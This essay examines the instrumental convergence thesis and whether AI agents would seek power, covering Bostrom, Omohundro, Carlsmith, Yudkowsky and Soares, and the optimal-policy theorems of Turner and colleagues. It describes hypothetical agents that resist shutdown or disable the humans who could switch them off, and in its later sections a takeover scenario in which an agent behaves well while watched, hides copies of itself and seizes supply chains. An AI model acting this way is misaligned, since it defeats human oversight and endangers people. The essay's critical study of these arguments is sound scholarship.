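# Instrumental convergence, power-seeking AI agents and the meaning of "benefit"

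## Instrumental convergence and two senses of "benefit"

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with many different goals will share some intermediate goals, because a few things are useful for almost any goal. People, for example, want money for purposes as different as raising a family and building a telescope. In AI theory, the claim is about AI agents, meaning systems that have goals in the outside world and act in whatever way they expect to serve those goals best. Their shared intermediate goals would include staying switched on, gathering resources and gaining power. Researchers who worry about catastrophic risks from AI often rest part of their case on this claim. If almost any goal gives an agent a reason to seek power, an AI system could come into conflict with people even if nobody gave it a hostile goal.

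Much of the disagreement depends on what "useful" means. Power can be useful in the sense that an agent is better off with it than without it, other things equal. It can also be useful in the sense that seeking it is the agent's best course, all things considered. Many things are useful only in the first sense, because pursuing them isn't worth the trouble.

### Goals, utility and intelligence

An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve a final goal. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin gives the example of someone who wants to stay dry and so has an instrumental reason to put up an umbrella. That reason disappears if the umbrella is full of holes or if the person would rather get wet. Instrumental reasons normally depend on both the facts and the goal, but instrumental convergence is the thesis that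 agents have reason to pursue certain means almost regardless of their goals.

To say how well an agent does by its own goals, writers in this field mostly use expected utility. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes that the agent ranks higher. The expected utility of an act is the average of those numbers over the act's possible outcomes, where each outcome counts in proportion to its probability:

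$$EU(a)=\sum_{o} P(o\mid a)\,u(o)$$

A translation program might have the final goal of producing good translations, scored from 0 (useless) to 1 (flawless). A cautious method is certain to produce a translation worth 0.7. A bolder method has a 60% chance of a flawless translation and a 40% chance of a useless one, so its expected utility is 0.6. A program that maximises expected utility will therefore choose the cautious method. This rule doesn't specify what the program ought to value. Tarsney (2025) stresses in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that assuming an agent maximises expected utility only describes how it picks means to its ends, and is compatible with any ranking of outcomes.

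Researchers disagree about whether real AI systems will choose in this way. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro thinks that self-improving systems will move towards doing so, because other ways of choosing waste resources. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a 2008 conference talk, he gives the example of a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. She will drive in circles, burning fuel and never getting anywhere she likes better. Tarsney uses expected utility in his own proofs but doubts that such arguments show that every highly capable agent must maximise it.

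The orthogonality thesis holds that an agent's intelligence places no real limit on which final goals it can have. *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, sets out this thesis and is also the source of the standard definition of instrumental convergence. Bostrom argues that a superintelligent machine could want only to count the grains of sand on a particular island. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means, which makes the thesis easier to accept. There may be moral truths that a fully rational being might find moving, but an agent could plan superbly while lacking whatever it takes to be moved by them.

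Bostrom concedes that a very simple system might not have the memory to hold a complicated goal, and that an intelligent agent with an urgent wish to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. More importantly, the thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which goals developers will produce or how hard it would be to give a machine the goals they intend.

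Bostrom describes three ways to predict what an unfamiliar agent will do, even if agents can have any final goal at all. If we know what its designers wanted and trust that they succeeded, we can predict that it will pursue the goal they intended. If we know that it is a copy of a human mind, we can expect it to keep human motives. If we know neither, we can use instrumental convergence and ask what almost any goal would give the agent reason to do. This lets us make predictions while knowing almost nothing about its final goal.

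### From the chess robot to Bostrom's list

Sharadin points to two older, related ideas. John Rawls's "primary goods" are things that a reasonable person would want whatever their conception of a good life, and Kant argued that limited beings, whatever their aims, will sometimes need one another's help. These ideas were comforting because they gave everyone a reason to cooperate.

Its AI version is less comforting. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", his word for tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In his talk the same year he used the example of a robot that wants only to play chess. If somebody switches it off, it plays no more chess, so it has a reason to stop them. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, adds that it could use more computing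 power, and money for chess books and tutors. Hence it has reason to break into computers and rob banks, as nothing in a utility function about chess counts against either. The general argument behind the example takes three sentences. Most goals require resources; more resources usually make better outcomes possible; so a system that maximises expected utility will develop subgoals of acquiring them. ("Usually" is doing some work there.)

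Bostrom took up the idea and dropped the word "drive", which to his ear suggested a psychological urge. Most people file their tax returns, he observes, and nobody would say they have a drive to. He proposed five convergent goals:

- self-preservation, because an agent that is still around later can go on working for its goal;
- goal-content integrity, which means keeping its present final goals, because a future self that wanted something else would work for something else;
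- cognitive enhancement, because better reasoning and better information tend to produce better decisions;
- technological perfection, which means finding more efficient ways to turn inputs into whatever the agent values;
- resource acquisition, because matter, energy, space and time go into nearly any project.

Power is not on the list. Later writers added it as an umbrella term. Tarsney explains that it fits because a dead agent can do nothing for its goals, while resources, information and intelligence all increase what a living one can do for them. In much of the formal work, "power" means having many options open, but in the arguments about catastrophe it means something closer to resource control, that is, command over things and people that matter to humanity. An agent could have power in the first sense without controlling anything that anybody else needs.

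### What "implying" joins

Bostrom defines convergent instrumental values in a single sentence. He writes that attaining them "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across many different goals and circumstances, "implying that these instrumental values are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". His 2014 book *Superintelligence* repeats the sentence, including the word "implying", but changes the agents to "a broad spectrum of situated intelligent agents".

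The sentence contains two claims. The value claim is that having certain things, such as power, would be useful for a wide range of goals. The pursuit claim is that agents with any of a wide range of goals would be rational to seek those things, or are likely to. Two critics also distinguish these claims. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, calls them the "convergent instrumental value thesis" and the "instrumental convergence thesis", and Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, calls them "Goal Realization" and "Goal Pursuit".

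The value claim is about an agent that already has the thing, while the pursuit claim is about an agent that doesn't have it yet and must decide whether to go after it. To infer the pursuit claim from the value claim, we also need to know what resources the attempt would take, how likely it is to fail, and what else the agent could do with the same time and effort.

Bostrom did notice this problem. In the 2012 paper, he writes that better technology is worth having only if its benefits outweigh what it takes to get it and learn to use it. He also imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips and, having made them, keeps gathering resources to check and recheck its count. He says in a footnote that it will continue as long as no other action has higher expected utility. "Implying" should probably be read as something like "making it likely, if the drawbacks are small enough". But this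 condition appears in the footnotes and surrounding discussion, not in the widely quoted definition.

Other authors have since used the same name for different claims. Thorstad lists several recent papers that define instrumental convergence purely as usefulness, which makes it the value claim alone. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment that is broadly sympathetic to the idea, uses the term more strictly. It counts a strategy as convergent only if, for the great majority of goals, the best plan the agent could find includes that strategy. The entry's example is a trip to San Francisco. A $20,000 plane ticket would get you there, and in that respect it beats staying at home, but someone else is selling a ticket for $400. The fact that the expensive ticket "would help" is therefore very weak evidence that a sensible traveller will buy it.

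So two people can both accept "instrumental convergence" even if one believes only that money is useful and the other believes that nearly every capable agent will acquire some.

### Two senses of benefit

"Benefit" can mean a local advantage or an all-things-considered benefit. A thing gives an agent a local advantage if having it serves the agent's goals better than not having it, with everything else held fixed. A course of action that gets the thing is an all-things-considered benefit if it serves those goals better than the agent's best alternative, counting every drawback, risk and forgone option.

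Suppose the translation program values speed as well as accuracy, and a client needs a contract translated this week. The program's operators offer it extra computing power. In the first version of the story, the new processors are already in the machine, and the program only has to start using them. It can then compare more candidate wordings for each clause in the same amount of time, which improves the translation. The processors give the program a local advantage, and accepting them is also an all-things-considered benefit because the program gives up nothing.

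In the second version the processors are the same, but to get them the program must stop work and wait three months. They are as useful as before, since the program would still translate better with them than without them, other things equal. But waiting is a poor plan, because this program values a decent translation this week more than an excellent one in three months. Waiting may be better than doing nothing, if a late translation is better than none, but it is worse than continuing to work without them. In a similar case from Gallow, an agent that only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and hoard resources on the way.

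People tend to conflate two distinctions. The first is between having a thing and pursuing it. The second is between holding everything else fixed and taking everything into account. The distinctions are independent, so we can ask four different questions about the processors.

| | Other things held fixed | Everything counted |
|---|---|---|
| Having them | Would the translation be better with the processors, if nothing else changed? (local advantage) | Would the program do better as their owner, once upkeep and other people's reactions count? |
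| Pursuing them | Would trying for them make sense, if trying cost nothing and took the place of nothing? | Is trying for them better than the best thing the program could do instead? (all-things-considered benefit) |

Much of the writing about power-seeking falls in the lower left corner. Joe Carlsmith, whose 2022 report is one of the main statements of the worry, says in a passage Tarsney quotes that agents with problematic objectives will generally have "incentives, other things equal, to gain and maintain forms of power". Although this claim about pursuit sounds like a forecast, "other things equal" sets aside the costs and alternatives that determine what an agent will actually do. The claim could be entirely correct even if the agent had better options than seeking power.

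The upper right corner is easy to overlook, but having power can hurt an agent, just as getting it can. The usual argument against this is that an agent can always ignore what it doesn't need. In the standard formal model of information, for instance, learning something never has negative value, because a decision maker can ignore a useless fact. Bostrom points out that this model leaves out the value an agent may place on not knowing certain things, and the possibility that others can see what it knows and treat it differently as a result. Extra options can hurt an agent in similar ways. Gallow argues that they take longer to think through, and that an agent with more options than its neighbours may face resentment and competition that it would otherwise have avoided.

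Upkeep is not always trivial either. One of Bostrom's footnotes describes the sea squirt larva, which swims about until it finds a suitable rock, fixes itself there permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. The larva does better without this intelligence, even though it did nothing to acquire it. Bostrom also imagines that a world government unsure of its own stability might decline to develop technologies that would make rebellion easier, however useful they were for other purposes, because their mere existence would be dangerous. Similarly, the translation program's new processors might attract thieves, or lead the operators to watch the more powerful program more closely and interrupt it more often. The program might then be worse off with the processors even if they were free.

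One can always exclude such cases by defining "power" as the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without drawbacks, so that more power is never a disadvantage. Gallow grants this but replies that birthday candles without drawbacks are never a disadvantage either, and nobody expects a future full of robots carrying birthday candles. A value claim that is true by definition doesn't help us identify which real things, such as money, servers or political office, would make an agent better off.

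### From useful to catastrophic

An argument that starts from the usefulness of power and ends in disaster has to pass through four claims about AI agents with a wide range of final goals:

1. Power would be useful for them to have.
2. It would be rational for them to seek it.
3. They will in fact seek it.
4. They will seek it to a catastrophic degree.

The first is the value claim. The second and third are two versions of the pursuit claim, which the literature does not always distinguish. Gallow's version is about what would be rational for an agent, while Thorstad's is about what agents are likely to do. The fourth is Thorstad's catastrophic pursuit claim, that many agents would seek so much power that their success would permanently disempower humanity.

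Even if power is useful to an agent, seeking it is rational only if it is beneficial all things considered, including the costs and alternatives discussed above. The further claim that agents will actually seek power when it is rational requires that they have goals in the relevant sense, notice what would serve those goals, and act accordingly. Bostrom expects greater intelligence to help them notice. But an agent can also seek power when doing so is not rational. The Arbital entry describes one way this could happen. Programmers give a system more computing power, its results improve, and training then reinforces whatever behaviour led to the extra computing power, even if the system doesn't understand why it helped. An AI system trained this way might keep collecting processors long after they had stopped being worth the wait. Seeing an agent gather resources is therefore evidence for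 the third claim, that agents actually seek power, but only indirect evidence for the second, that seeking it is rational.

The last step concerns how much power an agent would seek. Thorstad, like most people, hopes to receive a salary every month, which is a way of pursuing a modest amount of power. Very few people who want a salary also want total and permanent control over everyone else, and he thinks this is partly because most of them would find it unappealing even if they could achieve it. An AI agent might not find it unappealing, and if the orthogonality thesis is right, its intelligence alone doesn't guarantee that it would. But the first three claims could all be true of an agent that wanted only a few more processors and then resumed its translation work.

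## The view that almost any goal gives reason to seek power

Some writers think that a highly capable agent would seek far more than a few extra processors, however harmless its final goal. Bostrom ends his 2012 paper with an agent whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. In many situations, he writes, it would have reason to gather physical resources without limit and, where it could, to remove anything that might threaten it or its goals. He adds in a footnote that human beings might be threats and are certainly resources. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compare such agents to drivers, who have many destinations but nearly all need to stop for fuel. They think the danger comes from indifference, as with Bostrom's pi agent, which has no hostility toward people but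 no reason to spare them.

Proponents of this view start from the local advantage that survival, resources and technology would give an agent with an arbitrary goal. To conclude that a very capable agent would actually pursue these things, they add claims about how easily and safely it could get them and how much of them its goals could use.

### Survival

Bostrom's argument for self-preservation applies even to an agent that has no fear of death. If somebody deletes the pi agent and nobody else takes over its work, the digits it would have computed are lost.

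The computer scientist Stuart Russell's well-known line for this view is that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, an online exchange with other AI researchers, he supports it with a toy Markov decision process, a model in which an agent moves between situations and each choice determines the probabilities of what comes next. In Russell's example, a robot's only goal is to fetch coffee. A human has some probability, "however small", of switching it off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell says the best plan necessarily includes pressing the button, and he calls this "a simple mathematical observation".

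The observation is correct if the button is free. Suppose coffee is worth 1 to the robot and no coffee is worth 0, the human switches it off with probability $p$, and pressing the button costs the robot $c$, perhaps because the detour lets the coffee go cold. Then

$$EU(\text{ignore the button})=1-p,\qquad EU(\text{press it})=1-c$$

and the robot should press only if $p>c$. When $c$ is zero, any risk at all is enough, so the local advantage of being safe from the human is also an all-things-considered benefit. When $c$ is 0.01, a robot facing a one-in-a-thousand risk should leave the human alone.

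The computer scientist Yann LeCun replied to Russell that the robot's self-preservation instinct disappears once it has delivered the coffee. LeCun is right about a robot that wants to deliver only one cup. Bostrom's argument has the same limit, because Bostrom assumes a goal that extends some way into the future. The pi agent always has a reason to survive because pi has infinitely many decimals.

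Bostrom points out that software agents can copy themselves, so an agent's goal may not depend on any particular machine surviving, as long as something keeps working toward it. Omohundro expects advanced systems to store their data redundantly and spread copies of themselves across different places, since damage is usually local. An agent with many copies loses less when one is destroyed, but he thinks each copy will still prefer to preserve itself because it is surer of its own commitment to the goal than of anyone else's.

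He expects systems to guard their goals for much the same reason, but he thinks they might agree to change them in some circumstances. A very poor system might accept payment to change its goals and promote a marketer's products. A system defeated in war might accept new goals that keep part of the old ones if the alternative is destruction. In these cases, other considerations outweigh the "drive" to protect goals.

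### Resources

Nearly any project uses matter and energy, and with more of both, the pi agent could run more processors for longer. Omohundro adds that an agent has reason to get resources early, because it can then use them for longer and keep them away from rivals. An agent could get resources by trade, but also by manipulation, theft or murder.

Arbital gives a condition under which a goal would call for every available joule of energy. For every plan $\pi$, there has to be another plan $\pi'$ that uses one more joule and has higher expected utility:

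$$\forall \pi\ \exists \pi' :\quad J(\pi')=J(\pi)+1\quad\text{and}\quad EU(\pi')>EU(\pi)$$

where $J$ is the energy a plan uses. An agent that makes paperclips can always make more of them. An agent that only wants a button to stay pressed can build a stronger fortress around it and raise the probability of success from 0.999 to 0.9999. Even a benevolent agent that wants a flourishing civilisation could make it slightly larger, so the argument doesn't depend on the goal being bad or strange.

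Since the condition compares complete plans, meeting it would establish an all-things-considered benefit. But the examples mostly show that an agent could do more with an extra joule if it had one, which is only a local advantage. The entry tries to establish the broader benefit by asking whether a plan that acquires nothing further could do better still. If the stars within reach would yield $10^{55}$ paperclips, staying put seems unlikely to yield $10^{60}$. This argument is persuasive for an unopposed agent that can reach the stars, but much less so for an agent on one rented server deciding whether to steal a second.

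The entry also allows for exceptions, such as an agent with a bounded task and a penalty for large effects on the world, which might take only what the task requires. According to the entry, such agents would probably be rare among possible designs, and developers would have to build them deliberately.

Bostrom argues that even modest goals can lead to expansion. An agent that cares only about what happens on its home planet could still use matter from elsewhere to build defences for the planet and computers that work out better ways to run it. Each addition would help less than the last, but would also take less effort to obtain. Once the agent can build a von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that makes copies of itself from material it finds, it can settle much of the observable universe by launching just one successfully.

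An impatient agent might seem to be an exception, since it cares little about resources that arrive in the distant future. Bostrom answers this in a footnote. Suppose a probe launched at time $t$ would cost $C$ and bring in resources worth $B$, both valued as of the launch, and the agent multiplies everything at time $t$ by a discount factor $\delta^t$. The launch is worth

$$\delta^{t}(B-C)$$

to it now. The discount factor shrinks the cost and the benefit together, so if launching is worthwhile at all, it doesn't stop being worthwhile just because the date is far off. This leaves open whether $B$ is greater than $C$, and that depends on technology and opposition. Bostrom says that agents without cheap means of expansion may often find that it doesn't pay, and that a late starter may find everything already taken. His firmest claims about unlimited acquisition concern what he calls a singleton,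 an agent with no serious rivals that can settle global policy alone. For an agent that suspects it has powerful rivals, he says, the strategic considerations aren't yet well understood.

### Technology

Omohundro argues that an agent spends resources once to find a more efficient technique and then benefits for the rest of its life. If a faster method of computing pi saves $s$ units of energy a day and takes $K$ units to discover, the agent recovers that energy after $K/s$ days. An agent that expects to run for a million years can justify spending a very large $K$, and it saves more if it makes the discovery sooner. In his 2008 talk, Omohundro applies this to a system's own design and concludes that attempts to forbid self-improvement would fail, because an intelligent system would treat any barrier as a problem to solve.

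Omohundro also describes a "resource balance principle", which limits how much improvement an agent should want. A rational system divides its resources so that the last unit given to each part of itself adds the same expected utility. The pi agent should therefore stop looking for better algorithms when it would get more digits by using the next joule to calculate.

Bostrom is more explicit about the limits. He notes that handloom weavers may have had good reasons to resist mechanised looms, which made cloth more efficiently but made their skills obsolete. Whether a technology is an improvement depends on whose goals we measure it by and who else will have it. He adds that even a singleton might not develop a technology if it would never need it, if development would take too many resources, or if it had bound itself not to.

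He treats intelligence the same way. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little need to be intelligent itself. But he thinks an agent with fairly unbounded goals that could become the first superintelligence would place a very high value on improving its mind, because it might gain enough of an advantage to shape the whole future. Yudkowsky and Soares leave out most of these qualifications. They say that an artificial superintelligence would like to "push its technology to the limits of what's physically possible".

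### Carlsmith's six premises

The most detailed argument from useful power to catastrophe comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out six premises about the period up to 2070, each of which assumes that the earlier ones are true:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science or military strategy; that make and carry out plans; and that understand reasonably well what gaining power over people would do for them.
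2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build ones that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended and high-impact ways, causing, say, more than a trillion dollars of damage between them.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
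6. This will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith put the probability that all six premises are true at about 5% in April 2021 and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. He also wrote a shorter version, *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, for an Oxford University Press collection. Thorstad takes the same six premises from that version, which he cites as a 2025 publication.

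The third and fourth premises rely on the usefulness of power. In Thorstad's reconstruction, the third is plausible because it is hard to find useful goals that power wouldn't serve, and the fourth because power serves so many goals. The fifth relies on the usefulness of power too, since the systems must want enough power to displace people, but it also depends on whether people can stop them.

Carlsmith illustrates the link with an AI system that runs an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply two towns, but a fault in its objectives makes it supply only town A during certain storms. This does harm but isn't power-seeking, since the system doesn't hack into other computers to plan its deliveries or resist attempts to remove it. Carlsmith's version of instrumental convergence is that if such a system plans strategically in pursuit of its faulty objective, and understands what power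 could do for it, then "in general and by default" we should expect some unintended power-seeking too. This only requires that the system would seek power on some physically possible inputs, which it may never receive. Predictions about systems in use, such as the fourth premise, also require that they do receive such inputs.

His basic reason for the link is that power is extremely useful for accomplishing objectives, and is so "almost by definition". He suggests thinking of power as having many options. If an agent can already choose from a set of acts $A$, and power adds the acts in $B$, then

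$$\max_{a\in A\cup B}EU(a)\ \geq\ \max_{a\in A}EU(a)$$

The agent's best available act can't get worse, and it may get better. The formula leaves out what it takes to obtain $B$, so "almost by definition" supports only the value claim, in the sense that having power gives a local advantage. The formula also doesn't identify which real things count as power. For that, Carlsmith needs his further claim that money, computing power, energy and social influence are in fact useful for a very wide variety of objectives.

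When Carlsmith infers an incentive to gain power, he adds "other things equal", which sets aside costs and better alternatives. The expectation that systems will seek power "in general and by default" is stronger, because it requires that in some circumstances the incentive prevails and the system acts on it. Carlsmith says this claim is empirical, not conceptual, so the near-definitional truth that power is useful can't establish it alone.

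Carlsmith does offer some evidence. OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. It rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them. Both teams still learned to take control of the boxes and ramps as a means to those ends, and the hiders learned to lock away a ramp before the seekers could use it. But grabbing a ramp had little downside for the agents, nobody was trying to train the habit out of them, and Carlsmith says it isn't clear how much they were planning.

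### Why a capable agent might act on the reason

One objection is that people are intelligent and find power useful, yet most of them don't try to take over the world. Carlsmith quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who gives women as an example of a highly advanced form of intelligence without the urge to conquer. Carlsmith replies that most people have little to gain from seeking great power in their actual circumstances. Their rivals are about as able as they are, laws and other people restrain them, and many ways of gaining power would violate their own ethics. Few people should devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, because the likely return is too small for the effort, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars.

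The money is equally useful in both cases, but the downsides of getting it differ. Carlsmith therefore concedes that usefulness alone doesn't settle whether an agent will seek power, and argues that the downsides of seeking it matter too. Bostrom's self-copying probes are an extreme case of an opportunity with few downsides. If very capable agents face many such opportunities, with little danger of defeat or punishment, a local advantage will often be an all-things-considered benefit as well. Whether greater intelligence reduces the downsides of seeking power is disputed.

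Yudkowsky and Soares picture a superintelligence that cares about "a hundred or ten thousand or ten million strange things". Some of these preferences may be easy to satisfy, but if even one of them is open-ended, the agent will always have a use for more resources. To take an invented example, if each of a hundred goals had an independent 1% chance of being open-ended, the chance that at least one was would be $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. A longer list of goals therefore makes it less likely that the agent can be fully satisfied.

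Having many goals can also restrain an agent, since any one of them might count against a particular way of gaining power. A person who wants unlimited money may also want not to hurt anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that a superintelligence built with current methods would have no qualms about hurting people, or none strong enough to matter. The usefulness of resources doesn't support this assumption, which is about the goals that training produces.

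Their other addition applies even to goals that an agent could complete. Whatever the agent wants, they argue, it prefers a plan that is more likely to work. All else equal, it therefore prefers fast plans, because a plan that takes a week has fewer chances to go wrong than one that takes a century. For the same reason, it prefers plans in which other agents make few important decisions, so even a coffee robot that needs only one cup could want control of the kitchen.

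But an agent that is already very likely to succeed gains little from more power. If its present plan works with probability 0.999, extra power can add at most 0.001 of the goal's value. Trying to get power is also risky. If the attempt has a one-in-a-hundred chance of provoking people who would otherwise have left the agent alone, seeking power is the less reliable plan. So the argument from reliability works only if getting power takes few resources and carries little risk.

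Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a clever agent would make itself safe before doing anything provocative. They imagine it behaving well under observation while it places copies of itself where nobody would look. It then hires people for small, unsuspicious tasks until it controls its own supply chains, and only after that removes humanity's ability to interfere. They also think waiting is dangerous, because developers might modify the agent or shut it down at any moment, or build a rival superintelligence with which it would have to share the universe. Since the agent doesn't control when these things happen, they think it might even have to act before it is ready. If they are right about these dangers, leaving people alone is also risky, and seeking power only has to be better than that risky alternative.

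The pi agent now looks more threatening. Its goal is open-ended, and if it can gain power with little effort or risk, taking everything within reach may well be its best plan. Bostrom writes that such an agent might cooperate with people for as long as cooperation produces the most digits, and destroy them if it comes to expect more digits from doing so.

### Where they hedge and where they don't

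Omohundro sounds nearly certain when he says that a chess robot designed without care "will resist being turned off". He also proposes giving such systems cooperative goals and surrounding them with laws, which would make little sense if the drives were irresistible. Arbital likewise treats convergence as a fact about most possible goals, and denies that it is a forecast of what developers will build.

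Carlsmith goes furthest in questioning his own argument. He thinks training might produce systems that plan strategically for bad objectives but never consider plans that involve seeking power, since developers will punish such behaviour whenever they see it. He doubts this because such a system would have to understand the world well enough to see what power could do for it, yet consistently overlook this, which seems to him "a delicate dance". Still, he names this part of the argument as one of his top candidates for where abstract concepts might mislead.

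Carlsmith is especially cautious about one inference: if a system is planning for problematic objectives, seeking power would promote those objectives, and the system is in a position to recognise this, then we should expect it to seek power by default. He worries that "planning" might mean something too loose to support the conclusion. "Promote" raises a similar problem. If it means that seeking power would be better than every alternative, and not just better than doing nothing, the conclusion is reasonable, but then we need to know the drawbacks and the alternatives before we can say that seeking power promotes an objective.

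Yudkowsky and Soares are far more confident. They say that instrumental convergence allows "relatively easy calls" about what a superintelligence will do, and that the likely endgames are "reliably bad for humans". They do stress the "almost" in "almost any goal", and accept that an AI that deeply cares about people is possible. In a passage from their book, reproduced in *IABIED misc discussion thread*, they predict that most alien species wouldn't choose to have a large prime number of stones in every home, and compare this to predicting that your next lottery ticket won't win. They then reason in the same way about powerful AI systems made by anything like current methods. Their confidence here is about what such systems would ultimately want, which is a separate question from whether seeking power would help them get it.

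Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty and Carlsmith's figure of more than 10% are estimates of different things. Carlsmith's figure covers the whole chain, including whether anybody builds such systems by 2070 and whether their objectives go wrong, while the supplement's scenario begins with a superintelligence that already exists and has strange goals. They also disagree about the step from power being useful to an AI seeking it. Yudkowsky and Soares treat this as one of the easier things to predict about a superintelligence, but Carlsmith lists it among the most likely places for his argument to go wrong.

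## The view that theorems about optimal agents establish it

Carlsmith points out that extra options can't make an agent's best choice worse, but this leaves open whether they are worth the effort of getting. Some researchers have tried to settle this by describing a simplified world mathematically and proving which plans are best in it for a wide range of goals. The best-known proofs are in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which concludes that in many environments most goals make it optimal to keep options open and to avoid being switched off. If that is right, keeping options open in those environments is worth the effort for most goals.

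### States, actions and rewards

Their setting is the Markov decision process, the kind of model Russell used for his coffee robot, in which the agent's action in one state fixes the probabilities of the next. A state is a complete description of how things stand, such as the position of every piece on a chessboard. A reward function $R$ gives each state a number, which the agent collects whenever it is in that state. Finally, a discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 determines how much a delay reduces the value of a reward. An agent that passes through the states $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ gets a total of

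$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t)$$

A reward of 8 that is three steps away is worth 1 now if $\gamma$ is 0.5, and about 7.8 if $\gamma$ is 0.99.

A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. An optimal policy has the highest expected total discounted reward, and $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is that total when the agent starts in state $s$. The reward function therefore represents a final goal, and the optimal policy is what a perfect planner with that goal would do. Turner and colleagues use optimality as a stand-in for high intelligence.

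### Power as average success

They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Since $V^*$ measures how well an agent can do at one goal, they average it over many reward functions, drawn from some probability distribution:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

The definition subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent has no control over the state it is already in. The fraction in front turns a total, which would otherwise grow without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1, into something like an average reward per step.

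Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state and collects 0.5 per step on average, so its power is 1/2. An agent that can settle in either of two states will pick the better one, whose reward is 2/3 on average. With $n$ states to choose from, the average is $n/(n+1)$, or about 0.91 for ten states and 0.99 for a hundred. More options always help here, but an agent that already has a hundred gains very little from another.

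This formula measures the value of being in a powerful position. Turner and colleagues then prove two main results, one about such positions and one about the moves that lead to them. They define an "option" as a way of dividing one's time among states, so ten doors into the same room count as one option.

- States with more options have more power. If the options in one state include a copy of the options in another, possibly with different states playing the same roles, then the first state has at least as much power for most distributions of rewards.
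- Moves that keep more options open tend to be optimal. If one move leads to a region that contains a copy of the region another move leads to, and the agent can't enter either region in any other way, then the first move is optimal for most reward functions.

For example, a robot crossing a room has more options while a vase there is intact, so for most reward functions it is optimal not to smash the vase straight away.

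### Counting reshuffled goals

There are infinitely many reward functions, and some of them favour shutdown, so "most" needs a definition. Turner and colleagues take a reward function and consider every way of reshuffling its numbers among the states. They use "most" to mean that, for every starting reward function, at least as many of these reshufflings favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller one.

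Suppose an agent must choose between shutting down and going on. If it goes on, it can settle in end state A or end state B. Its objective is its long-run average reward, so the time it takes to reach an end state makes no difference. We can assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to shutdown, A and B in six ways.

| Shutdown | End state A | End state B | Best first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Go on |
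| 1 | 3 | 2 | Go on |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Go on |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Go on |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shut down |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shut down |

Shutdown is best in two of the six cases and going on is best in four. The general proof works by pairing cases like these. In any row where shutdown is best, swapping the rewards of shutdown and A makes going on best. Each shutdown row turns into a different going-on row, so shutdown can't be best more often than going on. Here two going-on rows are left over, because the agent can also settle in B.

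With 99 other end states instead of two, shutdown would be best in only one reshuffling in a hundred. Turner and colleagues apply this reasoning to Pac-Man without its usual scoring. A player that runs into a ghost reaches a single "game over" state, while a player that stays alive can still reach thousands of long-run outcomes. Staying alive is therefore optimal for most reward functions, even though hardly any resemble the game's real score.

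Under most reshufflings, the agent does best by avoiding shutdown, because shutdown is only one state. For the same reason, it usually does best by not settling in end state A, or in any other particular place. But a robot can pass through the middle of a room on its way somewhere else, and it can't pass through shutdown, so an agent whose best outcome lies anywhere else has to avoid shutdown completely.

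### What counts as best

An optimal policy is the best option in the model once every delay and risk the model contains is counted. The second result is therefore about all-things-considered benefit, at least within the model. This is an advance on the observation that options are useful.

We can see the difference by adding a delay to the example. Suppose the agent now discounts the future, and going on means spending one step at an unrewarded junction before it reaches A or B. Going on is then best only if

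$$\gamma\cdot\max\big(R(A),R(B)\big)>R(\text{shutdown})$$

When shutdown is worth 2 and the best alternative is worth 3, this requires $\gamma$ to be more than 2/3. An agent with a $\gamma$ of 0.6 should go on in only two of the six cases, so shutdown is now optimal in most of them. This doesn't contradict the theorem about moves, which holds for every discount rate but requires an exact copy of the smaller region, including its delays. Turner and colleagues prove their result about shutdown for agents that maximise long-run average reward, which a delay doesn't reduce.

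Now suppose resisting shutdown is risky. It works one time in ten, and otherwise the agent ends up dismantled, which adds a fourth end state. If we assign the rewards 1 to 4 in all 24 ways, going on is best in twelve cases and shutting down in the other twelve. The risk removes the majority for going on but doesn't create one for shutting down, because across these assignments being dismantled is as likely to have a higher reward than shutdown as a lower one. An agent should want much better odds than that if being dismantled would ruin its goal.

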